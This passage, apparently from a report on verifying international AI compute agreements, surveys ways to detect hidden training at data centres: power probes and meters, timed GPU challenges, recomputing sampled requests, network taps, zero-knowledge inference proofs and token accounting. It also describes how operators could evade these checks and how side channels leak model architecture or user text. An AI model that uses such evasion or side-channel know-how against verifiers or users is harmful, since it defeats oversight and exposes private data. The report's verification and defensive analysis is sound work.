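The method has the advantage of learning what is normal for the chip it monitors. The version of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detector that they had fitted to disguised training flagged all of Kimpson's declared prefill. The version they had fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4 per cent of the prefill but completely missed one kind of hidden training. The two studies recorded the current differently, which may partly explain these results. But a verifier using either detector would not have known in advance which error to expect.

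### When the reference recording is wrong

The disadvantage is that the reference must include every permitted kind of work. Kimpson distinguishes two ways an incomplete reference can fail.

In a *loud failure*, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets of recordings, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. This made it useless, but the verifier could see that something was wrong and make a new recording.

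A *silent failure* produces no such warning. Kimpson fitted the model to decode alone, then set the threshold using both decode and idle time. Idle time differed greatly from decode, so the model gave it high scores, and the threshold had to rise to keep the flagged share at 5 per cent. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on the declared work, so from outside it appeared to be working. The high threshold also hid that prefill was missing from the reference. An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by contaminating the reference, so the verifier has to supervise its recording.

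A verifier can check that a monitor detects training by running a job it knows to be training, which Kimpson calls a *positive control*. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. One such job would therefore have exposed the fault, but an agreement that bans training on those chips would have to make an exception for it.

Passing the control proves less than failing it, because a monitor can catch ordinary training and still miss hidden training that looks more like the permitted work. Kimpson found such a case. Ordinary training is the easiest kind to recognise, so the controls should include jobs that mix training with permitted work.

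References also go out of date. Kimpson fitted a model to a few minutes of decode from one day, and it flagged 29 per cent of the decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. Recording on several days largely fixed this for decode over the five days of the study. Kimpson did not test how large the reference would have to be for a commercial site, which might serve dozens of models and update its software every week.

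### From one GPU to 100,000

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each GPU at a 100,000-GPU site triggered alarms at that rate, the site would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour (100,000 ÷ 8.8).

A single event provides very little evidence about the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently, one event in 8.8 hours gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour across the site, and the lower bound is equivalent to about 7,000 a day.

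The rate for a busy site is even more uncertain, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, and the alarm occurred during that time. There were no alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode, but a test that short rules out only rates above 6.3 an hour per GPU, or 630,000 an hour across the site. The test day included no declared prefill.

Much longer recordings would settle this. If no events occur in a period, the true rate is very probably below about three per period. A site with 100,000 GPUs accumulates 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, so to show that the site would produce no more than one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million GPU-hours of permitted work without an alarm. Recording that much would take three days with a probe on every GPU, but more than 800 years with only one probe.

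However, the verifier can look at alarms in groups instead of investigating each one separately. In Kimpson's test an idle GPU spent at most about 0.1 per cent of its time in false alarm, so around 100 GPUs across the site would be in false alarm at any moment. A large hidden run would put thousands of connected GPUs into alarm together and keep them there. As with the classifier, grouping would not remove shared errors, such as those caused by a software update that changes the pattern of inference on every server overnight.

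Storage is a smaller obstacle. At Kimpson's sampling rate of about 200,000 two-byte readings a second, each GPU would produce 35 GB of data a day, and 100,000 GPUs would produce about 3.5 million GB. But the model uses only 25 summary figures per window. If each sensor calculated these figures itself and sent one set every second, the total would fall to under 1,000 GB a day.

### What survives at a shared meter

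A meter on a rack or building avoids the cost of thousands of probes, but it is unclear how much its readings can show when many jobs share the meter.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts of power. An electricity company would notice that much, but could not tell from the amount alone that the customer was running AI chips. The company would also have to cooperate, and an operator could generate its own power. The review suggests using power data alongside satellite images, since a disguised building may still draw an unusual amount of electricity.

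How the power draw changes over time is more informative. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their power draw rises and falls together, often about once a second. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 200 watts in step, the total swings by 2 megawatts, but if they swing at unrelated times, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 20 kilowatts. This is because the total of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of chips.

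Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a verifier looking for this rhythm. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame, allowing for slow drift because a hot or faulty chip slows down all the others. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift. The method that allows for drift caught at least 96 per cent in all conditions, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

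The simulated site had one main job, which took 90 per cent of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The method still found the main run when its share fell to 20 per cent. That covers a big run at a small site, but some important runs would take a smaller share. At the site with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example, an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasted the whole quarter would need only about 2,500 chips, or an eighth of the site. Separate meters for each row of racks would make such a run easier to find if its chips were close together. If the operator had scattered them, the verifier could look for the same faint rhythm in many rows at once, though nobody seems to have tested this.

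The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling needs about 3.4 readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The nine NVML counters that Rahman and Tajdari recorded would be too slow for this test, and so would an ordinary billing meter, which typically records energy every 15 or 30 minutes. *How to Catch a GPU* says that a cluster of 10,000 H100s has no distinctive power signature visible from outside. This is probably true of the data an electricity company keeps, but the simulations suggest that it would not be true of readings from a fast meter at the site.

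At a rate of one false alarm per hundred five-minute windows, each meter would raise about three a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. They give each window a value based on how its score ranks among windows of permitted work. A window at the edge of the top 1 per cent gets a value of 5, and one in the middle gets about 0.7. They keep a running product of the values over the day and raise an alarm when it passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a value of 5 are enough. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the method raised three false alarms.

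They tried eight ways of concealing the rhythm. The most effective hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. In a small experiment on a real GPU, this method needed 93 per cent more compute to train a model equally well. Longer monitoring would not have caught all the rest, since the evidence did not grow over time for 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

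Some permitted work is periodic. Servers that only run prefill, or that process a large batch of documents overnight, may repeat the same cycle for hours. The power controller in an A100 also produces a slow oscillation. The detector would also flag permitted training, so the method suits sites that have declared only inference.

The method also searches only for training steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Finding a run with longer steps would require longer frames, and the method does not cover training in which the chips aren't synchronized. Large batteries between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm from the meter's readings. Some operators may install them simply to protect the electricity grid from megawatt swings. The verifier would then need a meter between the chips and the batteries, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

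All these results come from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site. They say facility-scale measurements are proprietary. Until someone tests the method on a working data centre, the 96 per cent figure mainly shows that such a test is worth running.

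### Energy as a limit on hidden compute

A building meter also gives an energy total, and every operation uses some energy. It might seem that a verifier could subtract the energy for the declared work and treat the remainder as a limit on hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines this calculation:

hidden operations ≤ energy that the declaration might not account for ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

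Energy use is an imprecise check on declared work because energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure because honest work can use that much. If the declared work used the lower figure, about half of its energy allowance is left for hidden work, which could use 8-bit operations at as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The chip's spare time also limits hidden work, which has to fit around the declared work.

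Combining these limits, the researchers found that energy alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at its declared precision. This is a cautious upper bound that may exceed what any real schedule could achieve. In direct tests with matching energy totals, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. At the site with 20,000 H100s, that fraction of three months' capacity would be about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times the EU threshold.

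The bound falls to 0.059 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware, knows the clock speed, and can assume that any hidden work resembles language-model work and that the chip was never fully idle. The same site could still hide 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work, just under the threshold. No verifier can yet establish the clock speed independently. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The site totals are rough because the study measured single A100s through their built-in energy counter and did not extend the calculation to many chips.

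Energy readings are much better for checking whether chips declared idle were really idle. The A100s in the study drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, compared with about 370 watts under full load. After an allowance for meter error, the range of plausible idle power was 41 watts wide. Based on the energy use that the researchers measured for parts of a real language model, 41 watts would be enough to run the chip at about 5 per cent of its capacity. In the earlier example, the operator declared 4.0 million chip-hours as idle time and downtime. If H100s behaved similarly and measured power stayed at idle levels throughout, those hours could conceal only about 0.2 million chip-hours of full-speed work. An external meter would be somewhat less effective because it also measures fans and losses in the power supply.

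### Timed tasks

In the remaining option, which needs no sensor, the verifier sends a GPU a problem that takes a known amount of work, then checks both the answer and how long it took. A busy GPU takes longer, so a late answer suggests that the GPU is doing other work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* applies this idea to the hardest case, in which the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The researchers tested four kinds of task on NVIDIA T4 and H100 GPUs.

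One task is to search for an input whose hash falls below a target. The search time depends on luck, so it varies widely and the verifier has to average many runs. Another task is a chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors cannot speed up the chain, so its timing is more predictable.

A third task, multiplying large matrices, occupies the same circuits as most AI work. The verifier can check the product without repeating the multiplication, by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five such checks take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the original task. All three tasks took longer when the GPU was also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

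The fourth task tests memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that requires reading the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the reply takes longer. On the H100, it took more than 350 milliseconds longer, and the reply times with and without the move did not overlap. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters alongside the test, the model pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which the verifier could detect from the delay.

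The tests also use different resources. The three calculation tasks have to run continuously, which raises power use and slows the customer's work. The memory test takes almost no computing time but occupies most of the chip's memory, so it is poorly suited to a GPU that is supposed to be serving a large model. It would be more useful for chips that the operator has declared idle or agreed to leave unused. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, which leaves about 20 GB free during the test. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only about 1.25 billion parameters on one chip. A larger model would have to be spread over many chips.

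None of the four tasks shows whether the competing work is training or inference. The researchers ran only inference alongside the tasks and did not set pass marks or measure false-positive and false-negative rates, so the evidence does not yet support a finding of breach.

An operator could also use a hidden spare GPU of the same model to answer a challenge meant for a chip that was busy training. The study includes a way to identify a GPU's model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this cannot distinguish one H100 from another. The verifier could make the substitution expensive by challenging every declared chip at the same moment, since the operator would then need a spare for each busy chip.

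## Checking which model was served and on what terms

Some rules depend on which model answered a request and who sent the request. Power sensors and on-chip counters cannot show either. A regulator might approve one version of a model and prohibit the next, or allow a developer to offer a model to vetted security firms but not to the public. To check compliance, a verifier needs records of the requests and a way to find out whether those records are complete.

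### Three claims and the records behind them

| Claim | Records it needs | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "This site ran only inference" | Request logs with token counts; storage logs; hashes of the traffic between servers | Work that never entered the log; whether anyone later trained a model on the outputs |
| "Only the approved model answered" | A fingerprint of the approved model; attestation of the serving software; a log of which model handled each request | Parts of the system that the fingerprint does not cover; requests that went to other machines |
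| "We served only permitted customers and uses" | Identity checks; contracts; the access decision for each request, with the version of the policy behind it | Customers who resell access or lie about their purpose; harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests |

The simplest fingerprint of a model is a hash of its weights file. Even rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash, so the regulator has to approve every version the operator wants to serve. But low-rank adaptation usually stores its extra weights in a separate file, so an operator could change the model's behaviour and still show an auditor the original file with the right hash. A *system prompt*, the instructions an operator places before the user's text, can also change behaviour. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore proposes a fingerprint that also covers the number formats, any hidden prompts and the rule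 for choosing each word.

Attestation can show that the approved serving software started in a protected environment. That software can then check the model's fingerprint when loading it. The protection has a fairly small effect on performance. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which it reduced output by 2.9 per cent with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4 per cent with one request at a time. But the operator could still send some requests to a server outside the protected environment.

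Customers can do some checking without the operator's help by sending the same prompts many times and comparing the answers with those from a reference copy of the model. According to Song, such tests fail if the provider uses a different model for 20 per cent of requests or fewer.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, considers it technically feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. An operator's claims about its customers and their uses are much harder to prove, because the relevant facts are mostly outside the facility. A verifier can rerun the operator's usage filter on a sample of requests and check whether its decisions match those in the log. A match would show that the operator applied its policy, but the log would not show who was using a reseller's account.

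### Recomputing a sample of requests

The most direct way to test the claim that the operator served the approved model is to rerun some of the requests. The operator commits to the model's fingerprint and, every minute, to a Merkle root of all the requests and answers. Once the verifier has the roots, it chooses some entries at random. The operator gives those entries and the weights to a trusted machine that both sides have inspected and that cannot send data out. The machine reruns the requests and reports whether the answers match.

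The sample can be small. If a share *f* of the answers came from another model, the chance that *n* random reruns miss all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of answers substituted, 300 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With 0.1 per cent, the verifier needs about 3,000 reruns for the same chance. The required sample size does not depend on whether the site served a million requests or a trillion. However, no practical sample can enforce a rule that a single forbidden answer would breach.

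Rerunning a request also takes less machine time than answering it the first time, because the trusted machine already has the full answer and can process it in one pass, as it would a prompt.

A match shows that the approved model gives the logged answer, but not which chips produced it. Song makes the same point about his own cryptographic proofs, which show that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation but not which GPU ran it. That is probably enough for a customer, but it would not satisfy a verifier looking for hidden training, because the operator could answer every logged request with half the chips it declared and train on the rest.

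### Why an honest rerun can differ

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order in which it adds them can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software version, how the operator has divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chip handles together (the *batch size*). These tiny changes usually don't affect the text, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so two answers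 to the same prompt can then diverge completely.

One solution is to compare the model's internal numbers and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, stores a compact summary of these numbers as the model runs. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and it works across different types of GPU. Song reports that the summary takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, so a billion tokens would need only about 8 GB.

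Models also choose their words partly at random. Without the random seed, a verifier who compares only the text can tell whether each word was plausible, but not whether the approved model chose it. DiFR, another 2025 method that Song describes, can have the operator and verifier use the same seed, so that the rerun makes the same random choices. It scored above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4 bits, where 1 means perfect separation from the original and 0.5 means guessing.

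These results are strong, but a slightly modified model could still pass if its internal numbers were close enough to the original's to fall within the tolerance for rounding. The method could also make mistakes over millions of requests, despite its perfect score in experiments.

The other solution is to recreate the original conditions closely enough to get exactly the same numbers. Common inference software usually gives identical results when the hardware, software, weights, division among chips and batch size are all the same. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly during normal operation, and logging it means recording one extra number for each pass through the model. The verifier can then use a pass-or-fail test, and a failure might also reveal that the operator used different hardware from what it declared. However, the trusted machine has to match the operator's set-up,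 including every software update.

### Copying traffic with network taps

Recomputation tests only the requests in the log. An operator that leaves a forbidden customer's requests out of the log will pass every rerun, so the verifier needs its own record of the traffic.

A *network tap* is a device that copies the signals on a cable. On an optical fibre, it can be a splitter that diverts some of the light into a second fibre, so the copying doesn't involve the operator's software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, combines taps with recomputation. The verifier keeps signed hashes of the traffic, not the traffic itself. When it picks a moment to check, the operator has to produce data that matches the hash, and trusted machines have to be able to reproduce that data from the declared work. According to the paper, the evidence can identify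 each pass through the model and link it to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran, which would fill the gap that a matching rerun leaves.

Under this system, an operator would have difficulty explaining the network traffic from hidden training across many servers. The servers would have to exchange gradients, and no set of customer requests would reproduce that traffic. If the operator encrypts the traffic, it must give the trusted machines the keys. Otherwise, it could claim that any data was an encrypted answer.

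Taps on the cables between servers do not cover the fast links inside each server, but this gap matters little for large runs. Eight H100s in one server, running at 50 per cent MFU, could do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a quarter, roughly 1/300 of the EU threshold. The gap matters more for newer racks that link 72 GPUs internally, and for rules that prohibit even a small amount of fine-tuning.

A cable or radio link that nobody tapped would be a more serious problem, so the working paper adds physical monitoring and isolation from outside networks. It also proposes repeating the recomputation on several kinds of trusted machine, in case one is compromised, and wiping the chips' memory to make it harder for an operator to keep a partly trained model there between checks. All of this requires the operator to let another party install equipment throughout its network, which is a lot to ask of a cloud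 company but might be acceptable in an agreement between states.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

Recomputation requires a machine that the operator will trust with its weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for such a machine by letting the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it, such as the weights.

Roughly, the operator writes out the calculation as a long list of numbers linked by simple equations. It encodes the list so that one wrong number would change most of the encoded version, then commits to the result with a Merkle root. Checking a few random positions is very likely to expose an error anywhere in the calculation. The operator also mixes in random numbers so that the positions it discloses do not reveal the weights.

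On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that its *Frontier Red Team* page describes as progress on the *zkSNARK*, a type of proof that is short and quick to check. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights and attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can then check the proof on an ordinary processor.

The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

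| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the weights | About 39 minutes, once for every 16 million or so requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 processor cores |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

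FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for one of them, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number.

Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline for the comparison with ordinary processing is the time taken to process prompts, not to generate answers. Generation usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that generates long answers.

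At 110 tokens per second, proving a billion tokens would take 105 H100-days. The nearly one million proofs would fill 18 TB and take one 24-thread computer more than six months to check. Proving every answer is therefore unrealistic for a large service. But the earlier sample of 300 requests, at 1,024 tokens each, would take only about 47 minutes of GPU time to prove and 85 minutes to check. The operator would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones to prove.

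The bigger obstacle is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, while most services use floating-point. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest operator with ordinary software would therefore fail a strict check. FlashProve also has a looser setting that accepts tokens other than the first choice, within limits, but passing it does not establish how the operator generated the text. The operator could instead serve the integer version to its customers, but it would have to change its serving software to do so.

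Infobae lists other limits from Anthropic's report. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about them. The main benchmark covered only one generated token per request. A separate test that covered every token of the answer was no slower, but a verifier would have to check that the proof it received covered the whole answer.

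The fingerprint also has to come from someone who has examined the model. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros or have a pattern that makes the calculation trivial. The provider can then give a valid proof that its nominally huge model answered, although it did very little arithmetic. This matters if the verifier wants to use the proofs to account for chip time.

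Song proposes a different compromise, a system that leaves the ordinary floating-point software in place and proves only a random sample of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. In his tests it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed work. By default, however, it can accept an answer in which just under half of the computation was wrong. Tightening that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times the resources. Even at the default setting, proving took about 103 times as long as inference for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so Song suggests proving no more than 1 per cent of answers. His paper is a single-author preprint, and parts of its security argument are unresolved.

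*Sable* (2026) proves a calculation in which every rounding step is fixed, but does not yet hide the weights. For ordinary dense models, its proving time per parameter and token is similar to FlashProve's. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the calculation and reveals a few random paths through it. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

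For now, recomputation is the better choice when the operator and verifier can agree on a trusted machine, because it takes far less computation and works with existing models. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the operator will not put the weights on any machine the verifier has approved.

### Counting tokens against chip time

If the request logs are reliable, a verifier can use them to estimate how much computing the declared inference needed. A model with 17 billion active parameters needs about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, assuming two operations per active parameter. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak does 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A billion tokens therefore take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 40 per cent of one H100-day.

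The site with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example declared 30.0 million chip-hours of inference. Suppose its logs show that this model processed 100 trillion tokens in the quarter. At peak speed, this would have taken about 955,000 chip-hours, or 3 per cent of the declared time. The other 29 million hours did not necessarily go to something else, because this estimate assumes the chips ran at peak speed.

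Chip time that seems excessive for the number of tokens served could easily have gone to honest inference. Memory speed usually limits generation because the chip has to read the weights for every new token. A dense model with 17 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 34 GB, and an H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so reading the weights once takes about 10 milliseconds. Serving one user, the chip can generate at most about 100 tokens per second, and a billion tokens take around 117 days. Serving 100 users at once, it produces 100 tokens each time it reads the weights, and a billion tokens take a little over a day. Both times would be longer if they included reading each user's conversation. Honest operators could therefore differ by a factor of 100 in the chip time they need for the same number of tokens.

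A surplus of chip time is therefore weak evidence of hidden training. To free 12 per cent of its inference hours for the undeclared run in the earlier example, the operator would have to serve the same tokens about 14 per cent faster. When memory speed is the limit, it could do this by putting eight users in each batch instead of seven.

A log of batch sizes would help here too. The verifier could run a sample of the work on the same type of chip with the same batch size, measure how long it takes, and estimate the chip time for the whole quarter. Some error would remain because providers save the results of processing repeated prompts, so some tokens in the log need almost no arithmetic. Many also use a small model to draft the next few tokens for the large model to check, so the chips do work on tokens that no customer receives.

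The token account is much stronger evidence when the operator reports too many tokens. At peak speed, 30.0 million H100-hours are enough for about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ tokens with this model. If the operator claims more than that, the log is false or the declaration leaves out some chips. An operator might inflate its log to account for hours spent on training. If it kept the invented requests below the physical limit, the verifier could still compare the log with traffic recorded by a tap on the site's outside connection. The operator could get around this check by sending itself requests from elsewhere.

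### Inference-only chips

A proposal from October 2026 would restrict the hardware instead of monitoring how operators use it. More than two dozen researchers suggested that the United States and China pause the training of new frontier models for about ten years and produce *inference-only chips* instead of training-capable ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told the science magazine Nautilus that these chips would restrict operations that training needs, and that manufacturers could make them run only approved models. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*, the Canadian start-up Taalas has already built a single-model chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in its circuits, and switching to a new model means changing the chip's metal layers. Such hardware would make it much easier to show that a site ran only inference or only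 the approved model, but it would not show who the customers were. Operators could also use more flexible inference-only chips to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning, as long as they had other chips for the weight updates. Fithian acknowledges that the many training-capable chips already in use would still need monitoring, and says the tools for it will probably take some time to become solid.

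## Keeping customer and developer information private

Many of the inferences that help a verifier would also help a competitor. An auditor can estimate a model's number of parameters from the size of a saved checkpoint, and so could a rival company that obtained the storage logs. Operators therefore have good reason to resist handing over their records, and a verifier has to work out the fewest records it needs to test the claim.

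### What each record can expose

Cloud providers already hold much of this information. Heim and colleagues' list includes customers' names, billing addresses, device identifiers and access times, along with billing data and measurements of power and bandwidth for whole clusters. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. Most new exposure would therefore come from passing records to someone else, or from analysing them in ways the customer did not expect.

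| Record | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Customer and billing records | Who the customer is and how much it spends; a very large reservation may mean that a new model is coming |
| Scheduler logs | How often a developer runs experiments, how often they crash, and when a long run ends, which hints at a launch date |
| Storage and network logs | The model's size, the size of its training data, and how the developer divides work among chips |
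| On-chip counters | The type of work and possibly the model's architecture |
| Request logs and internal routing records | What users wrote and what the model answered |
| Attestation reports | Firmware versions, which would show an attacker which machines lack a security fix |
| Power meters | The site's real capacity, its busy periods and its outages |

### Are physical counters "content-agnostic"?

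Rahman and Tajdari call their nine NVML counters "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because reading them gives no access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers). That is true, but someone might still be able to infer hyperparameters from the readings.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested this with two of the nine signals, power and temperature. They took about seven readings a second for two minutes while an A40, a data-centre GPU, ran well-known public models. On average, a classifier correctly identified which of four families a language model belonged to 89 per cent of the time. In the two families they examined further, it identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) every time. Family identification was about as accurate when the GPU was also running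 other work. A customer on a shared GPU can take such readings without administrator rights, even when the provider has divided the chip between customers.

The perfect scores are less alarming than they seem because the classifier only had to choose between two models in one family and four in the other, all of which it had seen before, and none of the language models had more than about 3 billion parameters. The study doesn't show how much the same readings would reveal about an unreleased model spread over thousands of chips. But the models differed in their average power as well as in how their power varied over time, so slowing the readings to one a second would probably not remove the leak. When the researchers reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that customers should turn telemetry off for more sensitive uses.

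Sensors outside the chip can pick up more. Xiao, Feng and colleagues measured electromagnetic signals from five consumer GPUs from up to 6 metres away. They identified the boundaries between a model's layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and its hyperparameters with 94.0 per cent. *Kraken* (2026) reports extracting weights from a GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits, and includes a first study of leakage from language models at a distance. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several findings of this kind, although they too describe telemetry as privacy-preserving. Their probe took millions of readings a second, so an agreement to install one would need to strictly limit what the probe stores.

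These methods have not made it possible to copy a frontier model. The security researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin writes in Computer Architecture Today that they have often revealed a model's architecture, but none can reliably recover billions of weights. For now, developers have more reason to worry about rivals learning a model's design than reconstructing the whole model from its power use.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the record of which parts of the model, called experts, process each token can reveal a user's text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied a model that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. From those choices alone, they recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages. They estimate that the choices carry up to 206 bits of information per token, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary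 of 201,088 takes fewer than 18. Random errors in the record made recovery less accurate but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp already had the routing record when they began, and they did not systematically test longer passages. They advise protecting such records as carefully as the text itself.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used detailed GPU performance counters, among other channels, to infer which experts a model had chosen. In their tests, they inferred patients' private inputs with a success rate of 99.8 per cent and reconstructed 92.8 per cent of the model's responses. They assumed that the attacker's program ran on the same machine as the model.

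This evidence does not show that NVML readings reveal user text. A chip serving one user can generate about 100 tokens in the second between two readings, and a busy chip mixes the work of many users. "Content-agnostic" therefore fairly describes those readings with regard to user text, but it is misleading with regard to model architecture. It could be badly wrong for detailed performance counters.

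### Protections and what they cost the verifier

Every protection removes something a verifier might have wanted. The table starts with the simplest and ends with the strongest and most expensive.

| Protection | What it keeps private | What the verifier can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less, for example only tensor activity, clock speed and power | Memory use and traffic, which are clues to the model's size | Whether the work was training, at least with a classifier that needs the missing counters |
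| Aggregate the readings into totals | The rhythm of experiments and crashes | Short gaps in the records, and jobs with false labels |
| Delay release until after a launch | The launch date | Whether a run now under way breaks the rule |
| Restrict queries to an agreed list | Anything the list does not cover | Unexpected leads |
| Let the provider classify the work and report only the result | All the underlying records, from everyone but the provider | Whether the provider used the agreed method, and how often it was wrong |
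| Analyse the records inside a protected enclave | The records, from the verifier and any outside host | Patterns that the agreed program does not look for |
| Prove a statement without showing the data | Everything except the statement | Whether the records behind the proof were true and complete |

Aggregation gives limited protection if the totals are still reported for individual chips. An hourly average hides crashes but keeps the average power level, which helped distinguish the models in *Energon*. Combining the data from all of a customer's chips hides more. Delayed reporting protects a launch date but does little to protect longer-lasting secrets, such as a new architecture.

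Restrictions on queries need to account for what the answers reveal when combined. A provider might reasonably disclose the total compute used by all its customers, and also the total used by customers outside the car industry. If it has only one car company as a customer, subtracting the second figure from the first gives that company's total. The parties therefore need to approve the full list of questions as a set.

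If the provider does the classification, no new party sees the records. Heim and colleagues, who favour this arrangement for routine data, caution that analysing some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. The provider may also compete with its customer, as SpaceXAI does with its tenant Anthropic. A rule requiring SpaceXAI to study its tenants' workloads more closely would give it a reason to learn things Anthropic would rather keep private. A regulator could test a provider's classifier by renting chips under another name and running a job whose type it knows.

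An enclave, the protected environment described earlier, removes the need to trust the provider with the analysis. The operator sends in encrypted records, an approved program examines them, and only the result comes out. But customers can also run their own jobs in enclaves, which can conflict with monitoring. According to NVIDIA, an H100 in confidential-computing mode disables all its performance counters so that nobody can use them to spy on the job. A verifier then loses the arithmetic counters it needs to calculate total compute. ACM Queue describes a separate developer mode that supports performance debugging and appears in the attestation report. A verifier could ask for that mode, but the customer would give up some protection.

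The loss of speed is a smaller problem than establishing trust. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98 per cent of normal performance, but this is a vendor's figure and will not hold for every workload. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system is difficult to analyse because it lacks public specifications. A company might accept NVIDIA's assurances, but a rival government probably would not.

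Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust an enclave. Proving a statement about months of telemetry might take less computation than proving inference, since adding up readings is simple arithmetic. The proof would still depend on the readings being true.

### Did any customer pass 10²⁵ FLOP?

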